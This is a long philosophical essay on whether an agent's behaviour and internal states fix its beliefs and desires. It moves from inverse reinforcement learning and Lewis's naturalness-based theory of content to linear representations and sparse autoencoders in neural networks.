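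The sign-reversed agent is easy to dismiss when the reversal applies to everything it does, but harder to dismiss when the reversal is partial. On Elliott's account, commonsense psychology treats people as only roughly rational. Someone who keeps smoking while saying she would like to stop may want to smoke, or she may want to stop and be bad at acting on it. She is mostly rational on either interpretation, because they reverse the reward and the planner only for cigarettes.

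### How far behaviour fixes a reward

Even if we assume that the agent is rational, and know its beliefs and how much it discounts the future, its behaviour doesn't determine its reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have proved about this. If r is a reward function, h assigns any numbers at all to situations, and β is the discount factor, the following reward function produces the same behaviour:

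r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

Suppose an agent can walk home past a café or through a park. Getting home earns 10 from the café and 11 from the park, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. The routes are then worth 9 and 9.9, so the agent takes the park. Now let h be 5 at the café and 0 everywhere else. Heading for the café earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving it for home earns 10 − 5 = 5. The café route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Under the new reward function, the agent enjoys arriving at the café and dislikes leaving, but the two cancel out and it still takes the park. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies the reward up to a choice of h.

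Unlike the sign reversal, this ambiguity can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks divert the café road onto a bypass around the café, and getting home from the bypass is worth 10. Under the original reward function, the park is still better. Under the new one, the agent gains 4.5 for setting out towards the café and never loses it, so that route is worth 13.5 and the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify its reward up to a constant. They also warn that the common shortcut of assuming the reward of one action in each situation can give wrong predictions about new environments, even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

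Beliefs are easier to infer when we know what the agent wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could work out how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. Similarly, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy of an agent that reliably achieves many different goals. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to optimal and its goals require more steps, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for one-step goals. The proof relies on being able to set the agent's goals.

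Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict its behaviour in a new environment if we have seen it in only one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. They construct two models of the world that agree about everything observed so far, including success rates of 40% for the first treatment and 60% for the second. The AI must then treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI's past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it has, so we can't predict its choice. In other cases Bellot and colleagues can rule out some choices, and they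 derive exact limits on what an observer can infer. They also prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal how fair or harmful an AI believes its decisions to be.

The two medical models resemble Lewis's equivalent worlds, but we could tell the models apart by giving the AI the new patients and observing what it does. Such experiments can't rule out Lewis's swap, because his definition of fit already includes what a subject would do in all of them, and the swapped contents still fit.

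Research on language models has tried to measure the ambiguity or reduce it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain a model's preferences, and uses its spread to measure the remaining uncertainty. It assumes that the preferred output is more likely to be the one with the higher reward, so it doesn't consider the reversed pair. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but the spread doesn't include the uncertainty that the assumption removes. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to a model's failures and reports that this provably narrows the set of candidate reward functions.

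Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can single out a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and for any goal one can add a condition that the evidence so far doesn't test. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for most of their examples, since an experimenter can replace the cheese or feed the mouse first. Their objection is harder to answer when the added condition could make no difference to what the mouse sees or does, and Lewis's swap relies on conditions of this kind.

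### What access to internal states adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only a policy, but someone who can inspect a network's internals can rule out more interpretations. Suppose one layer gives each action a score and the network outputs the action with the highest score. An experimenter can alter a score and see the choice change, which shows that the network is not following a fixed policy regardless of reward. The experiment does not determine the sign of the scores, however. We could call them penalties and describe the network as always choosing the action with the largest penalty, and the wiring would be the same, as it was for the gate that computes AND or OR. The meaning of "desire" excludes this description, since a state that reliably prevents an outcome is not a desire for it. Any probe that reads a utility from a language model's activations needs the same assumption.

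Internal access is more useful for separating beliefs from desires. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, observes that almost any beliefs can make a subject's behaviour rational if we adjust the desires to match. An agent that walks away from its target may not want to reach it, or may be mistaken about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes for how an agent represents its surroundings and what it plans to do. If a probe shows that the agent represents the target in the wrong place and is heading there, its failure to reach the target is not evidence that it lacks the goal.

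None of this directly affects the world-swap, in which the causal role of every state is already given. If Ann were a network, two equivalent worlds would give her the same inputs and therefore the same activations, so no probe could tell the worlds apart.

Internal access could help indirectly if Ann's beliefs have parts that she reuses. Suppose one direction in her activation space is active whenever she sees or reads about a theft, and inactive when she thinks about the courier. The direction is then about theft, by the principles of fit, and its inactivity suggests that she doesn't expect the courier to steal the money. This would be a causal constraint on content of the kind Stalnaker favours, though he applies it to whole belief states and doubts that content can be built up from separate parts.

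An interpreter could still defend the thief-loving Ann by saying that an active direction means theft when she can find out what happened and honest delivery when she never will. That content fits all the same causes and effects. To reject it, we have to assume that the direction means the same thing in both sorts of case, and so prefer "theft" to the artificial alternative. Lewis justifies that preference on the grounds that "theft" is the more natural content.

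## Naturalness as the tie-breaker

Lewis rejects gerrymandered contents, such as the one that would rescue the thief-loving Ann, because they are unnatural. He first used naturalness to choose between interpretations of words, in reply to an argument by Hilary Putnam, and then applied it to the contents of thoughts. Applying it to the internal states that realize those thoughts requires a further premise, which is much easier to dispute.

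### Putnam's argument about reference

Putnam asked what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. Lewis restates the argument, and warns that his version may not be quite what Putnam intended:

1. An interpretation of our language is correct if it makes our ideal theory true. The ideal theory is the one we would hold at the end of inquiry, after all the observation and reasoning we needed.
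2. If the ideal theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, countless interpretations make it true.
3. So our words have no definite referents, and the ideal theory cannot be false.

The second step applies Newman's construction to a whole language. Gamester and Williams (2021), in *Radical parochialism about reference*, give a version that is easy to check. Their rule swaps Boris Johnson with a certain toothbrush and leaves everything else alone. They reinterpret the name "Boris Johnson" to refer to the toothbrush, and "is a Tory" to apply to whatever the rule pairs with a Tory. "Boris Johnson is a Tory" then means that the toothbrush's partner is a Tory. That partner is Boris Johnson, so the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. The same method works for any sentence and any swap.

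Lewis accepts the reasoning but rejects the first premise. Our words plainly have fairly definite referents, so something besides the truth of our theories must constrain them. He thinks causation, the constraint many philosophers would suggest, usually matters because we build causal links into our descriptions, as when someone thinks of a town as the one she has heard called "Castlemaine". Following G. H. Merrill, he suggests instead that some things are more *eligible* to be referred to than others, which philosophers now call reference magnetism.

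Lewis counts any collection of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Only a small minority of properties are natural, in that the things sharing them really resemble one another and owe their causal powers to them. Particular things can also be better or worse referents depending on how natural they are. Lewis contrasts Bruce, a cat, with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is the better referent because density and chemistry change abruptly where he ends. The best interpretation balances making our theory true against choosing natural referents. On this view, even an ideal theory could be false, because the only interpretations that make it true might be too unnatural to be correct.

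### Green and grue, adding and quadding

The standard example for thoughts is Nelson Goodman's invented colour, grue. Goodman defined it with a date, but Lewis's purpose is better served by a version in which something is grue if it is green and somebody sees it at some time, or blue and nobody ever does. A jeweller who has handled hundreds of green emeralds expects the rest to be green. An interpreter could also say that she expects them to be grue. The two expectations differ only about emeralds that nobody will ever see, so nothing in her evidence or behaviour favours either, as with the two worlds in Ann's case. Lewis's principles of humanity favour green, which they can do only if green is already a better candidate than grue. He says it is better because it is more natural.

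Saul Kripke's example is *quaddition*, which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever either number exceeds some bound. Suppose the bound is higher than any number a pupil has ever added. Her past answers fit both rules, and an interpreter can read anything she tells herself about the plus sign as an instruction to quadd. What she would do with larger numbers may not settle which rule she follows, because she might find the problem too hard and give up.

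Lewis defends the naive answer that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding does not. But we are entitled to that answer only if cases of adding really resemble one another in a way that cases of quadding don't. Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction", so addition is the default interpretation if nothing else favours either rule. A person can intend to quadd, for instance if she decides to take it up to tease philosophers, but then she has had a thought that doesn't fit well with interpreting her as intending to add.

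On Lewis's view, for a state to have a certain content is for the best interpretation to assign it that content, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. He therefore does not treat the presumption in favour of natural contents as a discovery about human psychology. He thinks we could not discover that people are uninterested in natural properties, because there is no fact about what interests them until we have applied the presumption. If he is right, the presumption also holds for a neural network, whether or not anything in its training favoured natural contents.

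### How long is the definition?

Few of the things we talk about are perfectly natural, so Lewis needs degrees of naturalness. He thinks that the perfectly natural properties of our world are those of fundamental physics, such as charge, and that others are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, makes this precise. We take a "canonical" language that has logical vocabulary and predicates for perfectly natural properties only. A property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition in that language, for example the number of connectives. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, borrows a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom from Ted Sider:

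∃x ∃y ( x is an electron and y is a proton and x orbits y )

This definition has two connectives, though a full one would be longer because protons consist of quarks. Defining a water molecule requires two such definitions for the hydrogen atoms, one for the oxygen atom, and a description of the bonds. To score a whole interpretation, Williams adds up the lengths of the definitions for all its words, and the lowest total is best. The toothbrush interpretation normally scores worse, since the definition of "is paired by the rule with a Tory" contains the whole definition of "is a Tory" and a little more.

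The lengths depend on the choice of language. Write S for "somebody sees it at some time", and call a thing bleen if it is blue and S, or green and not S. Then:

| Language with words for | Longer definition |
|---|---|
| green and blue | grue = (green and S) or (blue and not S) |
| grue and bleen | green = (grue and S) or (bleen and not S) |

The definitions have the same form, so length alone cannot favour green. Lewis noticed the same difficulty in his account of laws of nature, which identifies the laws with the regularities in the simplest and most informative true theory. Any theory can be shortened to "everything is F" if we introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds. Lewis therefore compared theories only when their basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. Length of definition can rank the other properties once we know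 which are the most natural, but it cannot tell us which those are. Williams (2007) points out that the logical words need a restriction as well, because a specially designed connective with twenty-five places could make a long definition short.

Williams tries choosing English as the canonical language to avoid metaphysics, and finds several faults. If the French apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call green, the word should refer to a slightly bluer colour, but on this approach it would refer to green. Aliens whose surroundings we have no words for could hardly refer to anything. There is also no reason to choose English over Mandarin.

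Another option is to give up on definitions and take it as basic that some properties are more natural than others. But an interpretation covers many words, and rankings for single words need not combine. Suppose that A, B and C are three interpretations of a language with three predicates, and rank them by how natural a property each assigns:

| | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
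| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

If interpretation A beats B on naturalness for two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, then no interpretation is best and the theory doesn't select one. Numerical definition lengths would avoid this problem because we could add them up, but nobody knows how to define "shoe" in terms of microphysics, and Williams doubts that such definitions exist for most of what we talk about.

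### Is the constraint just more theory?

Putnam foresaw that his opponents would propose extra constraints. He replied that to impose one, we must say or think something, such as "our words refer to natural things". This adds a sentence to our total theory, and the unwanted interpretations can make it true along with the rest by giving "natural" an unwanted referent. According to Lewis, the thought behind this reply is that if we don't interpret our language, nothing does.

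Lewis answers that we did not impose the constraint, so it doesn't matter that we couldn't. As Chalmers explains, we can write down any constraint as a theory, but it may constrain reference because it is true, not because we accept it. This seems a sufficient reply to Putnam, but it doesn't explain why this constraint holds rather than some other. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, thinks this question is the defensible part of Putnam's complaint. In "the best theory of our language that also respects causal links", the causal condition looks as if someone added it to get the right answers.

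He thinks naturalness can escape this charge. Suppose the best theory of how people use sentences determines the facts about meaning. Simplicity makes any theory better, and Lewis, in his account of laws, already measured it by length in the canonical language. A theory of meaning that assigns natural referents is shorter in that language, so the preference for natural referents follows from the ordinary preference for simple theories.

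### Can naturalness overrule speakers?

Chalmers asks whether naturalness could make people wrong about what their own words refer to, even if they know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is a simpler region than the one we draw on maps. Nearly everyone would then be mistaken about where Europe ends, a conclusion few people would accept.

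If naturalness never overrules such judgments, it seems to play no independent role in fixing reference. "Gold" refers to the element and not also to fool's gold, but informed speakers' own judgments settle that. Naturalness also seems to matter more for "mass" than for "weight", and least for "Canberra", which matches how natural we expect their referents to be. Chalmers infers that where naturalness matters, it is part of what speakers already mean, as if "gold" were short for "the natural kind that looks like this". Only the reference of "natural" would still depend on something beyond what speakers mean.

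A defender can say that naturalness only breaks ties left by speakers' theories and never overrides those theories. Chalmers grants that this may be the best option, but finds it suspicious that an outside constraint should so closely match what speakers think anyway.

Lewis needs the tie-breaking version for thought, and the suspicion is weaker there. If the jeweller insists that she means green and not grue, her insistence is a further thought, which an interpreter can reinterpret along with the others. Her judgments need contents before they can play the part that Chalmers gives to speakers' judgments, but naturalness need not be what supplies those contents. Chalmers himself suggests that a thought's role in reasoning may be a better candidate.

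### Worlds where "cat" refers to numbers

Williams's objection is that the most natural interpretation may be the wrong one. His target is the view that the correct interpretation best combines naturalness with making true all the platitudes that people accept. He argues as follows:

1. Suppose the platitudes are consistent with there being only finitely many things, say n. Then logic guarantees an interpretation on which all our words are about the numbers below n.
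2. Because everything is finite, we can state this interpretation by listing. "Cat" might apply to 3, 17 and 204, and so on through the dictionary. The list is enormous, but it has some fixed length.
3. The ordinary interpretation has to define "cat" from the bottom level of physics. In a world like ours where quarks consist of smaller particles, the definition is longer. If those particles have parts as well, it is longer again.
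4. So in some world that is exactly like ours from the quarks up, the ordinary interpretation is longer than the list, and people there who talk just as we do are referring to numbers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the list needs a million connectives and the ordinary interpretation needs 400,000, and that each new layer doubles the length of the ordinary interpretation. After two more layers, the ordinary interpretation needs 1.6 million connectives, making it longer than the list. Williams calls worlds where this happens *Pythagorean*. We don't know either length for our own world, so we can't rule out that it is Pythagorean.

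Drobňák replies that the lengths of definitions can be compared only if every candidate is defined in the same fundamental terms, and the arithmetical interpretation isn't defined in physical terms. This blocks the argument as stated, but a defender then has to explain how the word "seven" refers to a number. Williams's own remedy is to count some chemical or biological properties as perfectly natural, so that the definition of "cat" stays short whatever the underlying physics. He later observes that anyone who does this for biological properties may have to do it for psychological ones, including belief and desire. The account would then presuppose the states it was supposed to explain.

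The best reply may be that the arithmetical interpretation doesn't fit. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson imagines that O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge. If the sentence were about a mathematical structure, Daniels would have no reason to walk there. An interpretation has to make sense of what people do when they hear a sentence, as well as which sentences they accept. This is decisive for beliefs and desires, because the principles of fit tie their contents to perception and action before naturalness is considered. Extra layers of physics don't help the case for grue either, because the definition of grue contains the definitions of green and blue and gets longer whenever they do.

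### Did Lewis hold this view?

Many philosophers read Lewis as saying that a word means the most natural thing that roughly fits its use. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, denies that Lewis ever held this view. From 1969 onwards Lewis explained language by conventions: people try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of others. These conventions concern whole sentences, and single words may have any values that give the right results for sentences. In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), the main source for the usual reading, Lewis says that he will discuss language on Putnam's terms, although it would be better to start with thought. Schwarz concludes that Lewis was improving a position he didn't share. This would not have been out of character, since Lewis once criticised one of his own theories in a paper published under a pseudonym.

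Weatherson takes a middle position. On his reading, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, reasonableness affects which beliefs a charitable interpreter assigns, and those beliefs settle what sentences mean. He also separates two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. Metaphysically natural properties make things really resemble each other and appear in the laws of physics. Epistemically natural properties are safe to generalise from without special evidence. Colours have little metaphysical naturalness but a good deal of epistemic naturalness, while being an electron is metaphysically natural but perhaps not epistemically natural. Weatherson argues that Lewis's theory of content needs the epistemic kind.

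Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride defend the usual reading of Lewis. According to Schwarz's reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, they hold that conventions fix the truth conditions of sentences and magnetism then fixes the reference of words, so the two accounts complement each other. They also cite letters, including one from 2001 in which Lewis says fairly determinate content requires reference magnetism. Schwarz answers that the letters are compatible with naturalness playing an indirect role, through thought. He admits that a 1993 footnote counts against him, since Lewis says there that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought".

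The disagreement is mostly about words. Everyone agrees that in 1983 Lewis used naturalness to constrain the contents of thoughts, though Schwarz doubts that he needed to, because the other principles of humanity might already exclude most perverse contents. For example, it would be bizarre to want a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, regardless of whether that property is natural by the standards of physics.

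### From contents to internal states

Lewis says that his constraint on thought "concerns the content - not the thinker". He takes the functional roles of a subject's states as given and asks which contents to assign to those states. By then, we have already decided which states realize those roles.

The umbrella networks show why this matters. Compare three proposals, two about the unit b, which copies the rain input, and one about the variable that a look-up table defined in the network with only one working unit:

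| Proposed belief | State | Content |
|---|---|---|
| b, meaning that it is raining | Simple | Natural |
| b, meaning that it is raining if anyone will ever check, and dry otherwise | Simple | Gerrymandered |
| The look-up variable, meaning that it is raining | Gerrymandered | Natural |

Lewis's constraint rules out the second proposal but not the third, whose content is exactly as natural as the first's. It also can't be used to choose between b and b2, the copy of b in the deeper network, since both would mean that it is raining.

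An interpreter could score states and their contents together for naturalness. The recoded desire d′, which is on when b and d have the same value, would then score lower because any content that fits it is awkward, such as wanting to stay dry if and only if it is raining. But this goes beyond Lewis's procedure, and it still does not address the look-up variable.

Lewis's paper does contain material for a direct argument about states, in its discussion of causation. When butter melts in a hot skillet, the movement of the skillet's molecules causes the melting. We could describe a second event in the same place, the skillet's having whatever property plays the role of heat. Lewis denies that this is another cause, or even a genuine event, because the property is too disjunctive and depends too much on what happens elsewhere. In general, he holds that a property that is too unnatural cannot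 make anything happen. This gives the following argument:

1. A state realizes the role of a belief or desire only if it has the causes and effects that the role requires.
2. A state that is too unnatural causes nothing.
3. Gerrymandered states are too unnatural.
4. So no gerrymandered state realizes the role of a belief or desire.
5. Exactly one set of the remaining states fits the roles.
6. So exactly one set of states realizes them.

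The first premise follows from keeping "causes" in the definition.

The second premise depends on what causation is. Geiger and his coauthors hold that causation depends only on what would happen if things were different, and on that view the look-up variable counts as a cause. A researcher who treats swapping experiments as sufficient evidence of causation therefore cannot also accept the second premise. Role functionalists cannot accept it either. They identify pain with a higher-level property that resembles the one rejected in the skillet example, so the premise would imply that pain causes nothing. Lewis avoids this problem because he identifies pain with the state that plays the role.

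The third premise is plausible for look-up tables, whose definitions grow with the number of possible inputs, but much less plausible for d′. The definition of a single unit's being on is already immense when written in terms of fundamental physics, and defining d′ takes about two such definitions. Defining half the sum of h1 and h2, which is the belief in the network with mixed units, also takes about two. A limit on length that excluded d′ would probably exclude that belief too.

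The fifth premise is false for b and b2, and for the small XOR network in which either of two units could fill the same role.

A defender might prefer a comparative version that doesn't imply that gerrymandered states cause nothing. If reference magnetism is true of words, the phrase "the belief that it is raining" refers to the most natural internal state that fits the role well enough. This would favour b over any look-up variable, and d over d′ if single units are more natural than combinations of them. It would also replace Lewis's requirement that only one set of states fit with the weaker requirement that one set fit best. However, Schwarz and Weatherson say Lewis didn't hold this theory of words, and it would still leave a tie between b and b2.

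Both versions depend on metaphysical naturalness, because they concern real resemblance and causal power. If Weatherson is right, the preference for green over grue rests on epistemic naturalness. Someone could then accept everything Lewis says about the jeweller and still have no reason to prefer one internal state to another.

Gamester and Williams worry that even if naturalness makes our word "reference" pick out a single relation, a community that used the word for a rival relation, one that links "Boris Johnson" to a toothbrush, might explain just as much about language as we do. Our preference would then be parochial, like measuring tables in feet rather than metres. They think we can resist this conclusion only if we want the notion of reference for explanations that the rival relation could not provide. Similarly, if we could predict and explain a network's behaviour equally well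 with b or with a recoded rival, the greater naturalness of b might settle which of them the word "belief" refers to without giving us any reason to care which it is.

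## What could make a network's internal state natural

To exclude artificial realizers by their unnaturalness, a functionalist needs a way to rank a network's internal states from more to less natural. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have proposed several standards, and the umbrella networks supply good test cases for them:

- the unit b, which copies the rain input, and b2, its copy in the next layer;
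- half the sum of h1 and h2, which is the belief in the network with mixed units;
- d′, the recoded desire, which is on when b and d have the same value;
- the look-up variable, which tracks rain in a network with only one working unit because someone built a table to make it do so.

An ideal standard would reject d′ and the look-up variable, accept the belief in the mixed network, and choose between b and b2.

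### Distance from physics

On Lewis's standard, a state is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental physics. An activation is a number, and different machines can store the same number in different physical forms. The umbrella network could run on a graphics chip, on a phone, or on paper with a clerk doing the sums. When b is on, there may be charge in certain memory cells or ink in a certain column. No short physical definition of b being on covers all these cases, only a long list of alternatives joined by "or". Lewis thought quaddition less natural than addition for a similar reason. If belief is a property that a network keeps when it moves to new hardware, b is hardly more natural than the look-up variable.

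Lewis would consider one kind of machine at a time, because he identifies a belief with the state that plays the belief's role in creatures of that kind. Fixing the hardware shortens the definition of a state, but it can favour the wrong one. Computers usually reserve one bit of a stored number for its sign. In the mixed network, h2 is negative only when there is an instruction and no rain, so a single bit marks that combination. The simplest physical state is then the setting of that bit, which is neither the belief nor the desire. Getting the belief would require adding h1 and h2, which the chip need never do.

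Williams suggested counting some biological properties as perfectly natural, to keep the definition of "cat" short. We could similarly treat activations as basic and measure naturalness from them, as the other standards do. That makes the hardware irrelevant, but it gives up Lewis's reason for caring about naturalness, that things sharing a natural property really resemble one another. Two activations of 0.7 on different machines may have nothing in common except their place in the same calculation.

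### Single units

If activations are basic, the obvious candidates for natural states are the activations of single units. By this standard, b counts as natural and both d′ and the look-up variable do not, but neither does the belief in the mixed network, because no single unit carries it.

That last result is hard to defend, because the mixed network is a rewritten version of the original. In the original, the output unit adds b and d and compares the total with 1.5. If we replace b and d with their sum and their difference, and let the output read only the sum, we get the mixed network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose a test for this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If rewriting a network changes some quantity but not the function the network computes, that quantity is a property of how the network is written, not of the model. The claim that one direction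 carries the belief passes this test, but the claim that one unit carries it fails. The test still distinguishes some networks that behave the same way. No reversible recoding turns the single hidden unit of the third umbrella network into b and d, because that unit does not distinguish rain alone from an instruction alone.

The rewriting works because these hidden units pass on their totals unchanged. Many units in trained networks output 0 whenever their total is negative. Mixing the inputs of such units generally changes what the network does, so the units in those layers are not just an arbitrary choice of axes. Sutter and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that networks store information in single units, and describe most of the evidence for it as indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with individual units.

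In other parts of a network, the axes are not special. An attention head compares two words using a list of numbers for each, called the query for one and the key for the other. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In the basic design, any reversible linear change to the queries can be offset by a matching change to the keys, so the totals stay the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that even the angle between two directions in this space carries no information about the model.

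Single neurons have also worked poorly as units of explanation in practice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers first hoped neurons would be the basic units of explanation, but found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute this to the limited number of neurons, which forces a network to store several features in each. Geiger and colleagues report that they searched a trained network for the algorithm that solves the puzzle with two pairs, and found no sets of neurons that could serve as the algorithm's variables until they rotated the layer.

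Even when single units carry the right information, several realizers may meet the standard. Both b and b2 do, and in the small XOR network either of two units could fill one of the roles.

### Linear directions

By a looser standard, any direction in activation space is natural. The belief in the mixed network then qualifies, but the look-up variable does not. d′ in the original network does not qualify either, because no cut-off on a weighted sum of b and d separates the first and last rows of the table from the middle two.

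The exclusion of d′ is fragile, though. Suppose the same layer has another unit, a, which is on when b and d are both on. Then

d′ = 1 − b − d + 2a,

so d′ is now a weighted sum plus a constant, and we can read it along a direction. Large networks compute many such combinations, and each of them can turn a recoded state into a direction.

The word "direction" can also mean either the direction we use to read a state or the one we use to change it, and the two can differ. In a version of the network with h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, we read the belief by subtracting h2 from h1, but we change it without affecting the desire by altering h1 only. Yao and colleagues show that converting one kind of direction into the other requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths. A role definition needs both kinds, because a belief's causes determine what we should read and its effects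 depend on what we change.

Whether networks store information along directions is an empirical question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that networks represent all their features this way, from a weak claim, that they represent some of them this way. The idea became popular in 2013, when researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". A later set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test, but under 30% on a larger one. The survey lists evidence that modern language models have directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other features. In some of the studies it cites, pushing the activations along a direction changed the output accordingly.

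The survey also lists counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. One study found linear representations of relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) adds that when a feature lies along a curve, the direction that reads it can turn as its value changes, which it found in language models' estimates of a quantity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate some human-readable features well over a useful range. The circles are less damaging than some other counterexamples, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map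 can still isolate it if we allow a state to consist of two directions.

The answer can also depend on which content we look for. Researchers trained a language model on games of Othello and then used linear probes to read the board from its activations. The probes classified pieces as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but in a middle layer they reached 99% when classifying pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the model did not store the board linearly.

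The best argument for the linear standard is based on how networks compute. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out, so the next layer can immediately use information along a direction. This is true of the network regardless of who studies it. But it means only that the network needs fewer steps to use linearly encoded information, which is no reason to exclude a state that later layers can read in two steps.

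A linear restriction can therefore support the claim that information is easy for the rest of the network to use, but not the claim that the network has no other beliefs. It doesn't even establish that the network uses the information for a particular output, since the artificial states in *Parasite Features* came from linear maps.

### When two networks must agree up to a linear map

One group of theorems seems to give linear structure a firmer basis. Just before its output, a language model has a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out the basic result. If two such models have vectors of the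 same length and always assign the same probabilities, a single linear transformation turns one model's text vectors into the other's. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference token y0. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y0 is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)).
2. The two models assign the same probabilities, so this number is the same in both.
3. If the vectors have M entries, choose M tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y0) point in independent directions. This gives M linear equations relating f(x) to the other model's vector f′(x).
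4. Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every text.

The third step needs enough variety among the tokens, and A is reversible only if the texts are varied enough too. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many more than its vectors have entries, so this is a mild requirement. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops it and also allows the two models to have vectors of different lengths. It proves that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all the models that assign the same probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

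Real models never agree exactly, and near agreement in their probabilities does not guarantee similar vectors. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close by the usual measure but whose vectors are far from any linear match. They lengthen the token vectors until each model is almost certain of its answer, then rearrange the directions of the vectors for different groups of inputs. They found a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well, although wider networks had more similar representations in experiments with artificial data. Both they and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) propose stricter measures of closeness that do guarantee similar vectors.

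These theorems cover only the last layer before the output. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the approach to earlier layers. It shows that their representations are nearly fixed up to rigid transformations, such as rotations. The remaining error depends on how much the later layers stretch or squash distances.

The theorems don't show that a network has only one belief state, because they compare two networks and don't identify which direction within either one is the belief. The matrix A maps each direction in one network to a direction in the other, so it preserves the belief along with all its rivals. The theorems also give no reason to prefer linear states, since a state that depends on products of activations, as d′ does in the original umbrella network, still depends on products of activations after a linear transformation. So if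 two models always assign the same probabilities, the theorems suggest that they have the same candidates for belief in the last layer, however many there are.

### Sparse features

Since a layer has infinitely many directions, researchers often look for a much smaller set of meaningful ones with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers called *latents*, usually much longer than x itself, and sets most of them to 0. Its decoder has a direction for each latent, and it rebuilds x by multiplying each direction by the value of its latent and adding the results. Training minimises

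(squared distance between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (penalty for active latents).

The number λ controls how much sparsity matters, though some versions fix the number of active latents instead. The set of decoder directions is called the dictionary. By this standard, a state is natural if it is one of the latents.

Sparsity gives some reason to hope for a unique answer. Without it, we could mix the latents in any reversible way, adjust the decoder to compensate, and rebuild x just as well. Yao and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty on each latent leaves us free only to reorder the latents and change their signs.

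But the sparsest dictionary may not contain the belief. In the original umbrella network, both of these dictionaries rebuild every activation vector perfectly:

| Input | (b, d) | Active latents, dictionary of two | Active latents, dictionary of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and instruction | (1, 1) | "rain", "instruction" | "rain with instruction" |
| Rain only | (1, 0) | "rain" | "rain without instruction" |
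| Instruction only | (0, 1) | "instruction" | "instruction without rain" |
| Neither | (0, 0) | none | none |
| Total active | | 4 | 3 |

The dictionary of three is sparser, so training favours it if there is room for a third latent. None of its latents is on whenever there is rain, so none satisfies F1. Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

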